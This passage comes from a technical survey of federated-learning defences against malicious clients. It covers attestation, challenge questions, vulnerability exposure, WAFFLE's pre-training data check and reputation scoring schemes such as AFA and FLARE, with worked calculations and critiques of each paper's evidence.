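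In tests with 100 clients, attacks that redirected the program or overwrote its variables planted no working backdoor when Sentinel was active. On Raspberry Pi computers, Sentinel lengthened training by 8.7 to 20% and increased memory use by less than 1%, and the server needed a few milliseconds to verify each report. But Sentinel acts after training, so it doesn't save clients any work. It also cannot detect data that was already false before training. If an owner mislabels the images beforehand and the genuine program loads them normally, the log should look correct.

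### FedChallenger's questions

*FedChallenger* (Moyeen, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) is a defence in which the server questions clients about their machines and data and then filters their updates. At enrolment, each client and the server agree on a secret key and ask each other a set of questions on topics including processor speed, memory, fan speed, the size of the data folder, and hashes (short digital fingerprints) of data points at random positions. Both sides store the answers. In later rounds, the server repeats a random selection of the questions in encrypted form and compares the replies with the stored ones. A client can question the server in the same way and refuse to train if the answers don't match.

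The server multiplies a client's trust score by a fixed factor for every sufficiently similar reply and divides it by the same factor for every other reply. It treats the client as malicious unless the final score is above a threshold. This lets correct answers make up for wrong ones. Suppose the score starts at 1, the factor is 2 and the threshold is 1. A client that has altered its data fails two questions about hashes but answers eight about hardware correctly. Its score rises to $2^8/2^2 = 64$, so it passes. The prose description of the first round is stricter, as the server removes a client after a mismatch. An operator who uses this kind of check should reject any client that fails a data question.

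The checks can reveal a device that someone has swapped since enrolment, or data that an attacker has altered carelessly, but not a client that was already malicious when it enrolled, because the reference answers come from the client itself. Malware can also answer the questions from the original files while training on a poisoned copy. Honest clients may fail the checks too, because new photographs change the size of a phone's data folder, and deleting an old one may shift the position of every later item.

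Moyeen and colleagues offer a theorem on the chance that a malicious client keeps its trust score above the threshold after $d$ questions:

$$P(T \ge T_{\text{thresh}}) \le \left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)^{d-\log_\alpha (T_{\text{init}}/T_{\text{thresh}})}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the trust factor, $T_{\text{init}}$ the starting score and $T_{\text{thresh}}$ the threshold. With the values above and ten questions, the bound is one in 1,024. But a malicious owner who still has the enrolled device can answer all ten correctly and pass with certainty, so the bound cannot hold in general. The bound also shrinks when the operator chooses a larger $\alpha$, even though this does not make the questions harder.

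The experiments don't show how useful the questions are. Moyeen and colleagues simulated 100 clients on one laptop, so the clients had no separate processors or fans to ask about. They always tested the questions together with a filter that compares updates after training. An ablation study normally removes parts of a method to measure what each contributes, but theirs varied the share of compromised clients, the batch size and the learning rate, and never removed the questions. The reported gains in accuracy may therefore come entirely from the filter.

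### Known flaws and exposure

Genuine software can still have security flaws that let an attacker take over the device. An operator can estimate this risk from the client's patch level, a list of its installed software and the services it exposes to a network. Once the operator has the software list, checking it against a public database of known flaws takes little work. But the list may be wrong, because a compromised device can report a patch it doesn't have unless attestation covers the patch level. Collecting this information also creates a risk, because a list of vulnerable clients is useful to attackers.

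The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a security flaw from 0 to 10. Its base score reflects how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what access the attacker needs, whether a user must take part, and how much damage the attack can do. The base score describes the flaw in general, not a particular device.

Two hospital servers could have the same unpatched flaw, with a base score of 9.8 under CVSS version 3.1. Server A accepts connections from the whole internet, while server B accepts them only from machines on a closed local network. CVSS lets an operator adjust the score for local conditions, and changing the attack route from "network" to "adjacent" lowers B's score to 8.8. The reduction is small because the score still measures severity, not the chance of a break-in.

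Suppose the chance of a break-in is 2% a day for A and 0.01% a day for B. These figures are invented, but differences in exposure can be large. If both servers are clean today and nobody patches them, the chance that an attacker controls them after 30 days is

$$1-0.98^{30} \approx 45\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-0.9999^{30} \approx 0.3\%$$

An operator who selects by base score alone would treat them as equally risky.

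The same calculation shows why the result of a check must expire. If the daily chance of a break-in is $h$ and the operator accepts a chance of at most $q$ that a device has been compromised since its last check, the result is valid for

$$t = \frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln(1-h)}$$

days. With $q=5\%$, that is two and a half days for A and about 513 days for B. Nobody should rely on B's result for that long, because someone may discover a new flaw or connect the machine to the internet next week. Either event should trigger a new check at once. Puppala (2026), in *Zero-Trust Federated Learning for Connected Aftermarket Devices*, makes a similar point about diagnostic units and other equipment that owners add to a vehicle after buying it. Such a unit may be legitimate when someone installs it, then fall behind on firmware or come under an attacker's control through a stolen service account.

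An unpatched flaw gives an attacker a way into a client, but most owners of unpatched devices are honest, and a malicious owner may install every patch on the day it appears. If 500 of 1,000 phones lack an update and attackers control ten of those, refusing all 500 turns away 490 honest clients. These are likely to be older or cheaper phones, so the model also loses data from the people who own them. The server should hold a vulnerable client back until it installs the patch, but should not record the flaw as evidence of bad behaviour.

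Few published selection schemes seem to use live vulnerability data. *FedSelect-ME* (2025) scores clients on a security index, usefulness to the model and energy, but every client starts with the same security index, so in the first round the index cannot distinguish a patched client from an unpatched one. SecureFedPROM, which ranks clients on several criteria at once, applies to the later step of choosing among them.

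### Turning the evidence into an access rule

Attribute-based access control decides each request by applying a rule to properties of the requester, the thing it wants to use, the action and the circumstances. It differs from a list of approved names because the decision can change when the device changes. A federation might admit a client to a round only if all of these conditions hold:

- The client has registered, and its key is still valid.
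- Its attestation report is less than an hour old.
- Its training app is the current version.
- It has no flaw that attackers are known to exploit and that is reachable from the internet.

If attackers are exploiting the flaw in the hospital example, this rule admits server B but excludes server A until someone patches it or takes it off the internet. A fast processor and a large dataset can't make up for the flaw, as they could under a weighted score.

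Rules have the opposite weakness, since a client whose report is 61 minutes old fails outright. Puppala's design for vehicle equipment is less strict because it adds a third outcome. When a device requests a software update, a policy engine can allow the update, quarantine the device or challenge it, for example by requesting a fresh attestation. A federation could admit clients to training the same way, if someone handles the challenges. A rule also depends on accurate inputs, and it will admit any attacker whose attributes all meet its requirements.

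### WAFFLE's check of the data

All the checks so far can admit a client with bad data, apart from FedChallenger's hashes, which show only whether the data has changed. WAFFLE is an attempt to inspect the data without collecting it. Licciardi, Leo and Carbone (2026), in *Wavelet Scattering Transform and Fourier Representation for Offline Detection of Malicious Clients*, train a detector on the server before federated learning begins:

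1. The server takes public images of the same kind and resolution as the clients' images and distributes them among fictitious clients. Half of these clients get clean images, and half get images that the server has blurred or covered with random noise. The server generates new clients for each of 100 training passes.
2. It reduces each client's images to a short summary. Principal component analysis finds the patterns along which the images differ most, and the server adds these up, giving more weight to those that explain more of the variation. It then measures how much coarse and fine detail the result contains, using either a Fourier transform or a wavelet scattering transform.
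3. A small neural network learns to tell summaries of clean data from summaries of damaged data.
4. Each real client computes the same kind of summary from its own images and sends it once. The server runs the detector on it and excludes flagged clients before the first round.

A Fourier transform breaks an image into waves that extend across all of it. A wavelet scattering transform uses short waves of several sizes and orientations and averages their strength over small areas, so a slight shift or distortion of the image changes the result less. The wavelet summary is only 16 numbers, while clients may upload millions of model parameters in every round.

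The principal component analysis may take more computation than it appears to. Licciardi and colleagues describe it as taking on the order of $nD^2 + D^3$ steps for $n$ images with $D$ values each. A small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which is manageable. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528, and at four bytes per number, the table relating every pair of values would occupy about 90 gigabytes. An implementer would need one of the methods that avoid building this table. All clients must also use the same routine, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and a different sign changes the summary.

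### WAFFLE's results

Licciardi and colleagues tested the detector on 100 clients. The table gives the results for the wavelet version on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing) and the two CIFAR datasets. Precision and recall again refer to malicious clients, and the last column can be calculated from the other three.

| Dataset | Malicious at the start | Precision | Recall | Malicious share of the clients left |
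|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 40% | 96.3% | 58.2% | 22% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 97.6% | 92.9% | 5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 93.1% | 75.1% | 15% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90% | 100% | 49.1% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 100% | 83.8% | 59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 100% | 68.3% | 74% |

On CIFAR-10 with 40% malicious clients, the check removed 37 of the 40 malicious clients and about one of the 60 honest ones. By the earlier break-even condition, $c < p(s-h)$, such a check saves more work than it adds if it takes less than about 37% of the work of one local training, even if each client trains only once. Each client trained about 50 times in these tests, so the limit was far higher.

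Licciardi and colleagues stress that WAFFLE still works when 90% of clients are malicious, a level at which most filters fail. It avoids excluding honest clients, but most of the clients it keeps are still malicious on all three datasets, so a filter that needs an honest majority would still not be safe to use.

The Fourier version shows that a poor check can be worse than none. On CIFAR-100 with 40% malicious clients, its recall was 89.7% but its precision was only 40.5%, so it excluded about 53 of the 60 honest clients. Accuracy with plain averaging fell from 16.4% without a detector to 11.6% with it.

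Even the wavelet version changed the final accuracy very little:

| Dataset | No detector | WAFFLE with wavelets | Honest clients only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 73.7% | 74.9% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.7% | 49.6% | 50.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 16.4% | 16.5% | 17.0% |

These attacks lowered the accuracy of plain averaging by less than two percentage points, so the detector had little to recover, and the error ranges with and without it overlap. Adding WAFFLE reduced Krum's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 73.8% to 70.2%, although Licciardi and colleagues write that it improves every aggregation method they combined it with. WAFFLE helped more in a test of classifying text by sentiment, where the attackers scrambled the numerical representations of words and added noise. It raised accuracy from 38.53% to 42.71%, compared with 44.81% without an attack.

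All the image tests used honest clients with nearly identical mixes of labels. Licciardi and colleagues argue that an uneven mix wouldn't matter, because the detector responds to blur and noise rather than particular objects. That is plausible for differences in labels but not for differences in equipment. A clinic with an old scanner has blurred images, and WAFFLE is designed to exclude it. Whether it should be excluded depends on if the finished model will have to read such scans.

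### The theorem on exclusion

Licciardi and colleagues also prove that excluding malicious clients improves the average. Suppose there are $B$ honest and $M$ malicious clients, $K$ in total, all with equal weight. Honest updates are independent draws with mean $\theta_b$ and variance $\sigma_b^2$, and malicious updates are independent draws with mean $\theta_m$ and variance $\sigma_m^2$. The expected average over everyone is then

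$$\theta_b + \frac{M}{K}(\theta_m-\theta_b)$$

If the two means differ, the malicious clients pull the average away from the honest mean in proportion to their numbers. If the means are the same, exclusion can still reduce random variation. The variance of the average is $(B\sigma_b^2+M\sigma_m^2)/K^2$ with everyone included and $\sigma_b^2/B$ with honest clients only. The second is smaller when

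$$\sigma_m^2 > \left(2+\frac{M}{B}\right)\sigma_b^2$$

With 60 honest and 40 malicious clients, excluding the malicious ones reduces noise only if their updates have more than 2.67 times the variance of honest ones. With 10 honest and 90 malicious clients, the factor is 11. Below these thresholds, averaging over more updates removes more noise than the malicious updates add.

The theorem is correct but limited. It compares exclusion only with plain averaging, so it doesn't support the claim in the paper's introduction that exclusion has been proved to beat robust aggregation. It doesn't depend on when exclusion happens, so it applies equally to a perfect filter after training. It also assumes that the server excludes exactly the malicious clients and that all honest clients share one mean, which non-IID data violates. At the measured detection rates, exclusion reduces the shift caused by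 malicious clients on CIFAR-10 from 40% of the distance between the means to about 5%, but on Fashion-MNIST with 90% malicious clients it reduces the shift only from 90% to 82%.

### A clean summary followed by a poisoned update

WAFFLE cannot detect a client that computes its summary from clean images and then sends a poisoned update. The client computes the summary itself, and nothing ties the summary to the data the client trains on or the update it sends. An attacker with no clean images of its own can run the public code on public images and submit the resulting 16 numbers. Licciardi and colleagues leave falsified updates, backdoors and Sybil attacks to future work, and present WAFFLE as a first layer to combine with other defences.

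WAFFLE computes the summary from the images alone, so a client that labels every cat as a dog can truthfully send the same summary as it would with correct labels. The method therefore catches broken cameras and crude tampering with images, but misses label flipping, the most common attack in laboratory tests.

Attestation could close part of this gap by preventing a client from showing one dataset and training on another. To do this, a protected component computes the summary, makes the dataset read-only and records the training run, as in Sentinel. Random audits are an alternative. *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning* describes TrustFL, in which clients commit to the rounds they claim to have finished before they learn whether the server will verify those rounds. If the server audits each client in 5% of rounds and every audit detects cheating, an attacker who cheats in 20 rounds has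 a 64% chance of being caught. An attacker who cheats in one round has only a 5% chance, so audits at this rate give little protection against a backdoor that needs a single round.

### The study of aftermarket vehicle devices

Puppala combines several kinds of evidence in one system and reports how many poisoned updates get through. The study simulates 240 devices from 12 vendors, and each vendor acts as one training client. The server gives each update a score between 0 and 1, based on four kinds of evidence:

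- how its size and direction compare with the other updates
- whether it makes the model worse on test data that the server holds
- the age of the device's attestation, its repeated attempts to verify a signature, and how far its local model has drifted
- how the client compares with its earlier accepted updates

The server accepts updates that score above 0.62 and pass a set of mandatory security tests. It rejects those below 0.45 and gives the rest less weight. When 20% of selected clients were malicious, it accepted 18.7% of compromised updates and 88.9% of benign ones. Compromised updates therefore made up 5% of those accepted at full weight. About eight vendors trained in each of 80 rounds, so roughly 24 compromised updates still entered the model at full weight. The attackers scaled up harmful updates and labelled intrusions as harmless, so the test doesn't show how the system handles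 a carefully hidden backdoor.

Puppala generated all the data artificially and says the results don't establish how the system would perform in the field. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. With 20% malicious clients, plain federated averaging detected 69.0% of intrusions according to the results table, but 61.2% according to the text.

The server runs all four tests after clients have trained and produced updates. It could check the age of the attestation and the signature attempts when a client asks to join, and it could also consult a returning client's earlier record. It can't measure an update's size, direction or test performance until the client has trained. Puppala doesn't report results for each kind of evidence separately, so we can't tell how many of the compromised updates an early check would have prevented.

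## Scoring clients by their past behaviour

When a client returns for another round, the server can consider the client's past behaviour along with the evidence from enrolment. The usual summary is a trust score, a number that estimates how likely the client is to send an honest, useful update. The score takes almost no computation and requires nothing more from the client, but it depends on having a method for judging the client's earlier updates.

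### Where the verdicts come from

In most schemes, a post-training filter labels each update good or bad, and a client's trust score accumulates these labels. The score therefore estimates how often the client's updates pass the filter, which isn't the same as how often the client is honest.

Some filters don't produce labels that can be used to score clients. Trimmed mean produces none, and Krum approves only one update per round, so if seven of ten clients are honest, each honest client is approved in about one round in seven. A score that counted the other six rounds as bad would give every client a bad score. Under secure aggregation, a server can at best draw weaker evidence from the results of whole rounds.

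Where labels exist, accumulating them can turn a weak filter into a fairly good one. Suppose a filter misses 30% of malicious updates and wrongly flags 20% of honest ones, and its mistakes in different rounds are independent. After 20 rounds, a malicious client has a 1.7% chance of having more good labels than bad, and an honest client has about a 0.06% chance of having more bad labels than good.

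Assuming that a filter's mistakes are independent from round to round is optimistic. A filter that flags a clinic because its scanner is old will flag it again in later rounds. In a test by Dou and colleagues, the FLAME filter flagged 43% of honest clients. If those flags fell on different clients each round, every client would have a middling record after 20 rounds, but if they fell on the same clients, 43% of an honest federation would have 20 bad verdicts out of 20. A longer record would then only add to the false evidence against them.

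Wan, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, acknowledge this dependence in their own design, where the step that selects clients relies on two later filters to tell it which updates were malicious. A test by Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven (2025), in *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation*, shows what happens when a server relies on history alone. They trained a detector of attacks on a 5G network with ten clients, seven of them malicious. Their system weights each update by its distance from the centre of the group and by the client's record:

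| Weighting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Current distance and history | 98.66% |
| Current distance only | 84.77% |
| History only | 78.52% |

Even the history-only version needed the distance measurements to build clients' records. It did worst because attackers could do damage before their records reflected the attacks. The exact figures deserve some caution because Sheikhi and colleagues call all their comparisons with other methods statistically significant, although six of the nine reported p-values are above 0.05.

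### The beta score

The simplest defensible score follows from two assumptions. Each client has a fixed but unknown chance $\theta$ of earning a good verdict, and before any evidence arrives, every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the client then earns $g$ good and $b$ bad verdicts, the probability of that record is proportional to $\theta^g(1-\theta)^b$. Bayes' rule turns this into a beta distribution for $\theta$ with parameters $g+1$ and $b+1$, and the mean of that distribution is the score:

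$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta^{\,g+1}(1-\theta)^b\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{\,g}(1-\theta)^b\,d\theta} = \frac{g+1}{g+b+2}$$

A new client scores 0.5. One good verdict raises it to 0.67, and 20 good verdicts raise it to 0.95.

The mean does not show how much evidence it is based on. A client with one good verdict and a client with 19 good and 9 bad verdicts both score 0.67, but the standard deviation of the distribution is 0.24 for the first and 0.08 for the second. A server can take this difference into account if it keeps both counts, but not if it stores only the score.

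### Forgetting

The assumption of a fixed $\theta$ fails as soon as an attacker takes over an honest client, or an honest-looking client changes its behaviour. Suppose a client behaves for 20 rounds and then sends five bad updates, all of which the filter detects. Its score is

$$\frac{20+1}{20+5+2} = 0.78$$

which is still higher than the score of a newcomer with one clean round.

The usual remedy is to let old verdicts fade. Before adding each round's verdict, the server multiplies both counts by a factor $\lambda$ below 1. With $\lambda=0.9$, the 20 good rounds add up to only 8.78, because the oldest have almost vanished. Five rounds later they have faded to 5.19, and the five bad verdicts count for 4.10. The score is now

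$$\frac{5.19+1}{5.19+4.10+2} = 0.55$$

The total weight of all verdicts can never exceed $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is ten here, so a client's good behaviour can never count for more than ten clean rounds. Even a perfect client can't score above 11/12, or about 0.92.

Sheikhi and colleagues use a shorter formula with much the same effect:

$$r_{t+1} = \rho\, r_t + (1-\rho)\,\phi_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the score, $\phi_t$ is the filter's mark for the round (between 0 and 1), and $\rho$ sets how long past marks influence the score. With $\rho=0.9$ and a starting score of 0.5, the same client also ends at 0.55. But this version doesn't record how many marks the score is based on.

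Forgetting also helps attackers. If a client sends five detected bad updates as soon as it joins, its score without forgetting is 0.14 and stays there until it sends honest updates. With forgetting, the score is 0.16. If the counts fade every round, whether or not the client takes part, the score rises to 0.40 after 20 idle rounds. If the client behaves well for those 20 rounds instead, its score reaches 0.87, compared with 0.78 without forgetting.

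A server can close the first loophole by letting bad verdicts fade only when the client receives new verdicts. The attacker who stays away then keeps its score of 0.16. Good verdicts can still fade with time, since a clean record from last year is weak evidence of who controls the machine now. No similar rule stops a client from regaining trust through good work, and an operator may want to allow this for a hospital that has removed malware from its server.

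### AFA: blocking clients for good

Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu (2019), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging*, combined a filter, a beta score and a permanent ban in a method called adaptive federated averaging, or AFA. The filter works on each round as follows:

1. The server averages the clients' models and measures how closely each one points in the same direction as the average (its cosine similarity, from −1 to 1).
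2. If the mean similarity is below the median, the server discards clients that are more than two standard deviations below the median.
3. Otherwise it discards those more than two standard deviations above the median. This catches clients whose enormous values have dragged the average towards themselves.
4. It averages the remaining models and repeats the test with a wider limit until it finds nobody else to discard.

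The verdicts go into a beta score with a more cautious start, $(g+3)/(g+b+6)$. The server multiplies each accepted client's weight in the average by this score, and blocks a client for the rest of training when

$$P(\theta \le 0.5 \mid g, b) > 0.95$$

The rule tests for a 95% probability that the client's updates are bad at least half the time, so it uses the whole distribution, not just the mean.

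The experiments used four datasets and either 10 or 100 clients, 30% of them bad, and all clients took part in every round. Some bad clients sent random values, some labelled every example with the same class, and some trained on noisy data. On three datasets, AFA blocked every bad client, mostly within ten rounds. On handwritten digits with ten clients and false labels, AFA's error was 2.96%, compared with 78.98% for Multi-Krum. Blocking also reduces the federation's communication, by 28.5% when AFA removes the clients sending random values after five of 100 rounds.

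Muñoz-González and colleagues give five as the minimum number of bad verdicts. By their formula, the server is 94.5% sure after five and passes 95% only after a sixth, so the minimum may be six.

AFA did badly at finding clients with noisy images on CIFAR-10, blocking 20% of them in the ten-client test and 2.7% in the hundred-client test. The noise did no harm there, since plain averaging had an error of 30.0% with the noisy clients and 30.1% without any, so AFA had little basis for blocking their updates. The researchers had called these clients bad because of the noise added to their images. An operator who wants to remove faulty equipment can't rely on AFA to find it.

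The blocking results cover only bad clients, so they don't show how often honest clients were blocked. Each client received an equal, random share of the data, so no honest client had unusual data. In a real federation, a clinic that the filter flags in 60% of rounds will eventually meet the condition for a permanent ban.

AFA's score for a client gives old verdicts as much weight as new ones, although Muñoz-González and colleagues describe it as a hidden Markov model, a type of model in which an unseen state can change over time. After 20 good verdicts, a client is banned only after 33 bad ones in a row. The filter still discards each bad update it detects, so the main harms are wasted training and the larger weight given to a trusted client's undetected bad updates.

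### The four-pronged defence: the worse of two records

Wan and colleagues designed their selection step to fix this weakness in AFA and in MAB-RFL, an earlier scheme that uses a filter's verdicts to learn which clients to invite. The server keeps two sets of verdict counts for each client, one for its whole history and one for the last ten rounds in which it took part. It uses whichever set has the lower share of good verdicts.

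For the client with 20 good and five bad verdicts, the overall share is 80% and the recent share is 50%, so the server uses the recent record and the mean score is 6/12, or 0.50. Five more bad updates bring it down to 1/12. A client with the opposite history, 20 bad verdicts and then ten good ones, has a perfect recent record, but the server uses the overall one and scores it 11/32, or 0.34. A client therefore loses trust quickly and regains it slowly. Waiting doesn't help either, because the recent record covers ten participations, however far apart they are. (The server draws a random value from the beta distribution instead of using its mean, so that clients with short records still get chances.)

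The other three parts of the defence act after training. The server rejects any two updates that point in nearly the same direction, since colluding attackers often send near copies. It then searches the rest for outliers and corrects slightly distorted updates with a small neural network. All 50 clients, including the 15 malicious ones, train in the first ten rounds so that the server has a record of each client before it starts choosing. During those rounds, only the filters protect the model.

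Removing one part of the method at a time shows how much the record of past behaviour contributes. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 100 rounds, averaged over three runs. In the "little is enough" attack, colluding clients add noise just small enough to pass for normal variation among honest clients. In the sign-flipping attack, a client reverses the direction of its update.

| Version | Little is enough | Label flipping | Sign flipping |
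|---|---|---|---|
| Complete defence | 73.43% | 74.26% | 73.42% |
| Without selection by record | 72.86% | 72.38% | 70.05% |
| Without the test for near copies | 68.58% | 73.89% | 73.34% |
| Without the outlier test | 72.30% | 63.76% | 67.96% |

Selecting clients by their record added between 0.57 and 3.37 percentage points across all the attacks tested, while the outlier test added 10.5 points against label flipping. These results are consistent with the filters providing most of the protection and the record mainly keeping clients known to have misbehaved from taking up places.

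However, the experiment doesn't test whether the record with the shorter memory catches a client that turns bad later, which is the reason for keeping two records. None of the attacks begins with a period of good behaviour.

### FLARE: several kinds of evidence

Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, score more than the filter's yes or no. Their server calculates three values for each client that has just trained:

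- **Consistency:** how closely the update points in the same direction as the client's own earlier updates. The new comparison counts for 30% and the previous value for 70%.
- **Normality:** how far the update is from the average of the round. The value is 1 up to a distance of 2.5 and then falls exponentially, so a distance of 4.5 gives $e^{-0.5 \times 2} = 0.37$.
- **Regularity:** 70% for how often the client has taken part recently and 30% for how steady its response times are.

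A weighted sum gives the reputation, and the weights change with the stage of training and the kind of attack that the server thinks it is facing. The server compares the reputation with a threshold of

$$\Theta = 0.5 + 0.4 \times \text{convergence} - 0.5 \times \text{share of suspicious clients}$$

The server trusts clients that score above $\Theta$, gives less weight to those between $\Theta/2$ and $\Theta$, and excludes those below $\Theta/2$. After each round, scores above $\Theta/2$ rise by 0.05 and the others fall by 0.15.

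Each value has a weakness. Consistency can miss an attacker that has been malicious since the first round, because its behaviour matches its own past. Regularity lowers the score of an honest phone with a poor connection, and when the server invites only ten of 100 clients per round, even a reliable client takes part in about a tenth of rounds. The threshold also falls when the server finds many suspicious clients. This keeps the server from excluding too many clients during an attack, but an attacker could deliberately let some of its clients be flagged to lower the threshold for the rest.

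The paper leaves two further points for implementers to settle. The distance in the normality value adds up deviations over all parameters. In the CIFAR-10 network, with 11.2 million parameters, an ordinary client would be at a distance of over 3,000, so the limit of 2.5 makes sense only after rescaling. The published algorithm also applies the steps of 0.05 and 0.15 to every client, including those that did not take part in the round. Taken literally, this lets a client rise from 0.30 to 1.00 by missing 14 rounds, if the threshold stays at 0.5. When the client next trains, the server overwrites the result with a newly calculated reputation.

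The experiments ran for 200 rounds with ten of the 100 clients in each, so each client took part about 20 times. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92.2% when 5% of clients sent random noise and 85.1% when 30% did. With 30% sending noise, accuracy dropped to 77.6% without the three-part score, and to 76.7% when the server accepted or rejected clients outright instead of reducing their weight.

FLARE was much less effective against ALIE, also called the "little is enough" attack. With 20% of clients malicious, accuracy was 86.3% on handwritten digits but only 29.3% on CIFAR-10 and 22.6% on photographs of house numbers. The malicious updates look normal in every round, so the filter registers no evidence that could build up in a client's record.

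It is unclear how many malicious clients FLARE identified. The results include an F1 score of 0.958 on digits with no attack, when there were no malicious clients to detect, and the F1 scores under ALIE match the accuracies exactly. The F1 scores therefore probably measure how well the model classified images rather than how well FLARE detected malicious clients.

The next table applies each rule to the client from the earlier example, assuming that the filter classifies every update correctly. For FLARE, it starts from 0.5 and uses only the fixed steps.

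| Rule | After 20 good updates | After 5 more, all bad |
|---|---|---|
| Beta score | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Beta score with forgetting (0.9) | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| AFA | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Four-pronged defence (mean) | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| FLARE's steps | 1.00 | 0.25 |

### Building trust before attacking

An attacker who knows that the server keeps records can behave well until it has a high score, which takes little computing. If local training takes ten minutes, 20 honest rounds take three hours and 20 minutes and give the federation 20 useful updates. If the attacker means to ruin the model over many rounds, basing scores mainly on recent rounds is a reasonable defence, because the attacker's score falls soon after the bad updates start.

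Shortening the memory of a score does not help against a backdoor that needs only one round. The server invites the client because of its clean record, and the client gets its first bad verdict only in the round when it attacks. A high score can even make the attack worse by giving the client more weight. Under AFA, a client with 20 good verdicts has 1.77 times the weight of a newcomer with the same amount of data.

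To limit the harm a trusted client can do, the server should run the filter on its most trusted clients too and cap the influence of any single update. FLARE caps influence by shrinking every update whose norm exceeds the median for the round. A server can also choose participants so that one trusted client turning malicious does limited harm, but that is part of the selection rule rather than the score.

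Some attackers mix good and bad rounds indefinitely. FLARE is meant to deter this by lowering a client's score three times as much for a bad verdict as it raises it for a good one, but the score stays level if one in every four verdicts is bad. Younesi and colleagues tested attackers that behave well 70% of the time. Under these score changes alone, such a client's score falls only if the filter detects more than five in six of its attacks. If the filter detects two in three, the score rises.

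In that test, with 20% of clients malicious, FLARE reached 87.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell to 80.2% when Younesi and colleagues switched off the mechanism that lowers reputations over time. They take this as evidence that the mechanism stops clients from regaining trust by behaving well for a while. But switching it off reduced accuracy by nearly as much (6.6 points, compared with 6.8) under an attack that only scales up bad updates in every round, so the mechanism seems to help generally and not especially against mixed behaviour.

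### Returning under a new identity

If registration is easy, a client with a bad record can discard it by registering again. This benefits the client whenever its score is below the starting score. Under AFA, a client whose every update is judged bad lasts six rounds, so an attacker needs 17 identities to keep one such client active for 100 rounds. If identities are freely available, even a permanent ban interrupts the attacker only briefly.

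The scoring schemes mostly assume that a client cannot return under a new identity. Younesi and colleagues state that clients cannot forge identities. Chahoud, Mourad and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Driven On-Demand Scheme for Client Deployment in Federated Learning*, recruit volunteer devices by sending them the training software in a sealed package called a container. They write that an expelled device cannot come back under a different ID because the system deploys its own software on each device, but they don't test this. A container shows which software the server sent, but recognising the same phone after its owner has reset it requires a hardware identity or a registration that is hard to repeat.

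The operator can also discourage attackers from re-registering by lowering the starting score. With the formula $(g+1)/(g+b+5)$, a newcomer scores 0.2 instead of 0.5, so an attacker whose score has fallen to 0.14 gains little by registering again. The lower start also holds back honest newcomers, who need three good verdicts to reach 0.5 and can earn them only if the server invites them. A low starting score therefore suits a federation where newcomers are rare and new identities are easy to create. If re-registering is already difficult, a neutral starting score of 0.5 does less harm.

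### Clients that rate each other

Some schemes ask clients to report on one another, which gives the server information it can't get from the updates. But malicious clients can use these reports to praise their accomplices, as Sheikhi and colleagues warn, and to accuse everyone else.

Suppose ten clients rate one another from 0 to 1, and three of them collude. The seven honest clients can't tell who is malicious, so they give everyone 0.8. The colluders give each other 1 and everyone else 0. An honest client then averages (6 × 0.8 + 3 × 0)/9 = 0.53, while a colluder averages (7 × 0.8 + 2 × 1)/9 = 0.84. The colluders therefore rank above the honest clients without having sent any updates.

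If the server takes the median rating instead, every client scores 0.8. This removes the colluders' advantage but also shows that the ratings contained no useful information about who was malicious. Weighting each rating by the rater's trust score helps only if the server gets the trust scores from another source, since the colluders would otherwise raise each other's trust scores through their ratings.

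A safer approach is for the server to ask clients for facts it can check. In the system by Chahoud and colleagues, neighbouring devices share logs with an orchestrator, a device that supervises the clients in one area. The orchestrator counts contradictions between a client's reports and its own records, and each one lowers that client's trust score. This works for what the orchestrator has observed itself. When two clients contradict each other about something it hasn't observed, it can't determine which one is wrong.

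### Starting scores for newcomers

A server that always prefers the clients with the highest scores will never invite a newcomer, and a newcomer can't earn a score without training. The four-pronged defence avoids this by letting every client train for the first ten rounds, but that doesn't help clients who join later.

Chahoud and colleagues predict a newcomer's trust from the records of similar devices. Their method has three steps:

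1. The orchestrators send the server their logs on earlier clients, including location, type of device, use of resources and the trust each client earned.
2. The server builds a decision tree, which splits the clients into groups by asking about one property at a time. At each step, it picks the question that most reduces the spread of trust within the groups.
3. The newcomer answers the same questions and starts with the trust that the tree predicts for its group.

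Suppose two tablets earned trust scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and two phones earned 0.5 and 0.4. The standard deviation of all four scores is 0.21. Splitting them by device type reduces it to 0.05 within each group, so the tree makes that split. A new tablet starts at 0.85 and a new phone at 0.45.

The system also limits how many highly trusted clients can take part in a round, which reserves some places for newcomers whatever their predicted scores.

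In a simulation with 50 clients, based on real records of people's movements, the model learned to predict the next place a person would visit. It converged by round 20 with predicted starting scores and took much longer with random ones. Random scores are a weak comparison, though, because they favour some newcomers over others for no reason, which a neutral score of 0.5 for everyone would avoid. The experiment doesn't show whether the decision tree's predictions work better than that neutral score.

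Predicting trust from group membership is unfair, because the owner of a cheap phone starts with a lower score if other people with cheap phones had unreliable connections or unusual data. An attacker who learns that tablets start at 0.85 can also claim to be using a tablet. Attestation can confirm the type of device, but the attacker can still buy a tablet. It is best to give a predicted score the weight of two or three verdicts, so that the client's own behaviour soon outweighs it.

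### When clients rarely return

All of these scores depend on clients taking part repeatedly. In a federation of a million phones that trains for 1,000 rounds with 1,000 phones in each, a phone takes part once on average. With random selection, about 37% of the phones never train, another 37% train once, and 8% train three times or more. Around 63% of selections go to a phone with no record, and only about 600 phones take part at least six times, the minimum for AFA to block a client.

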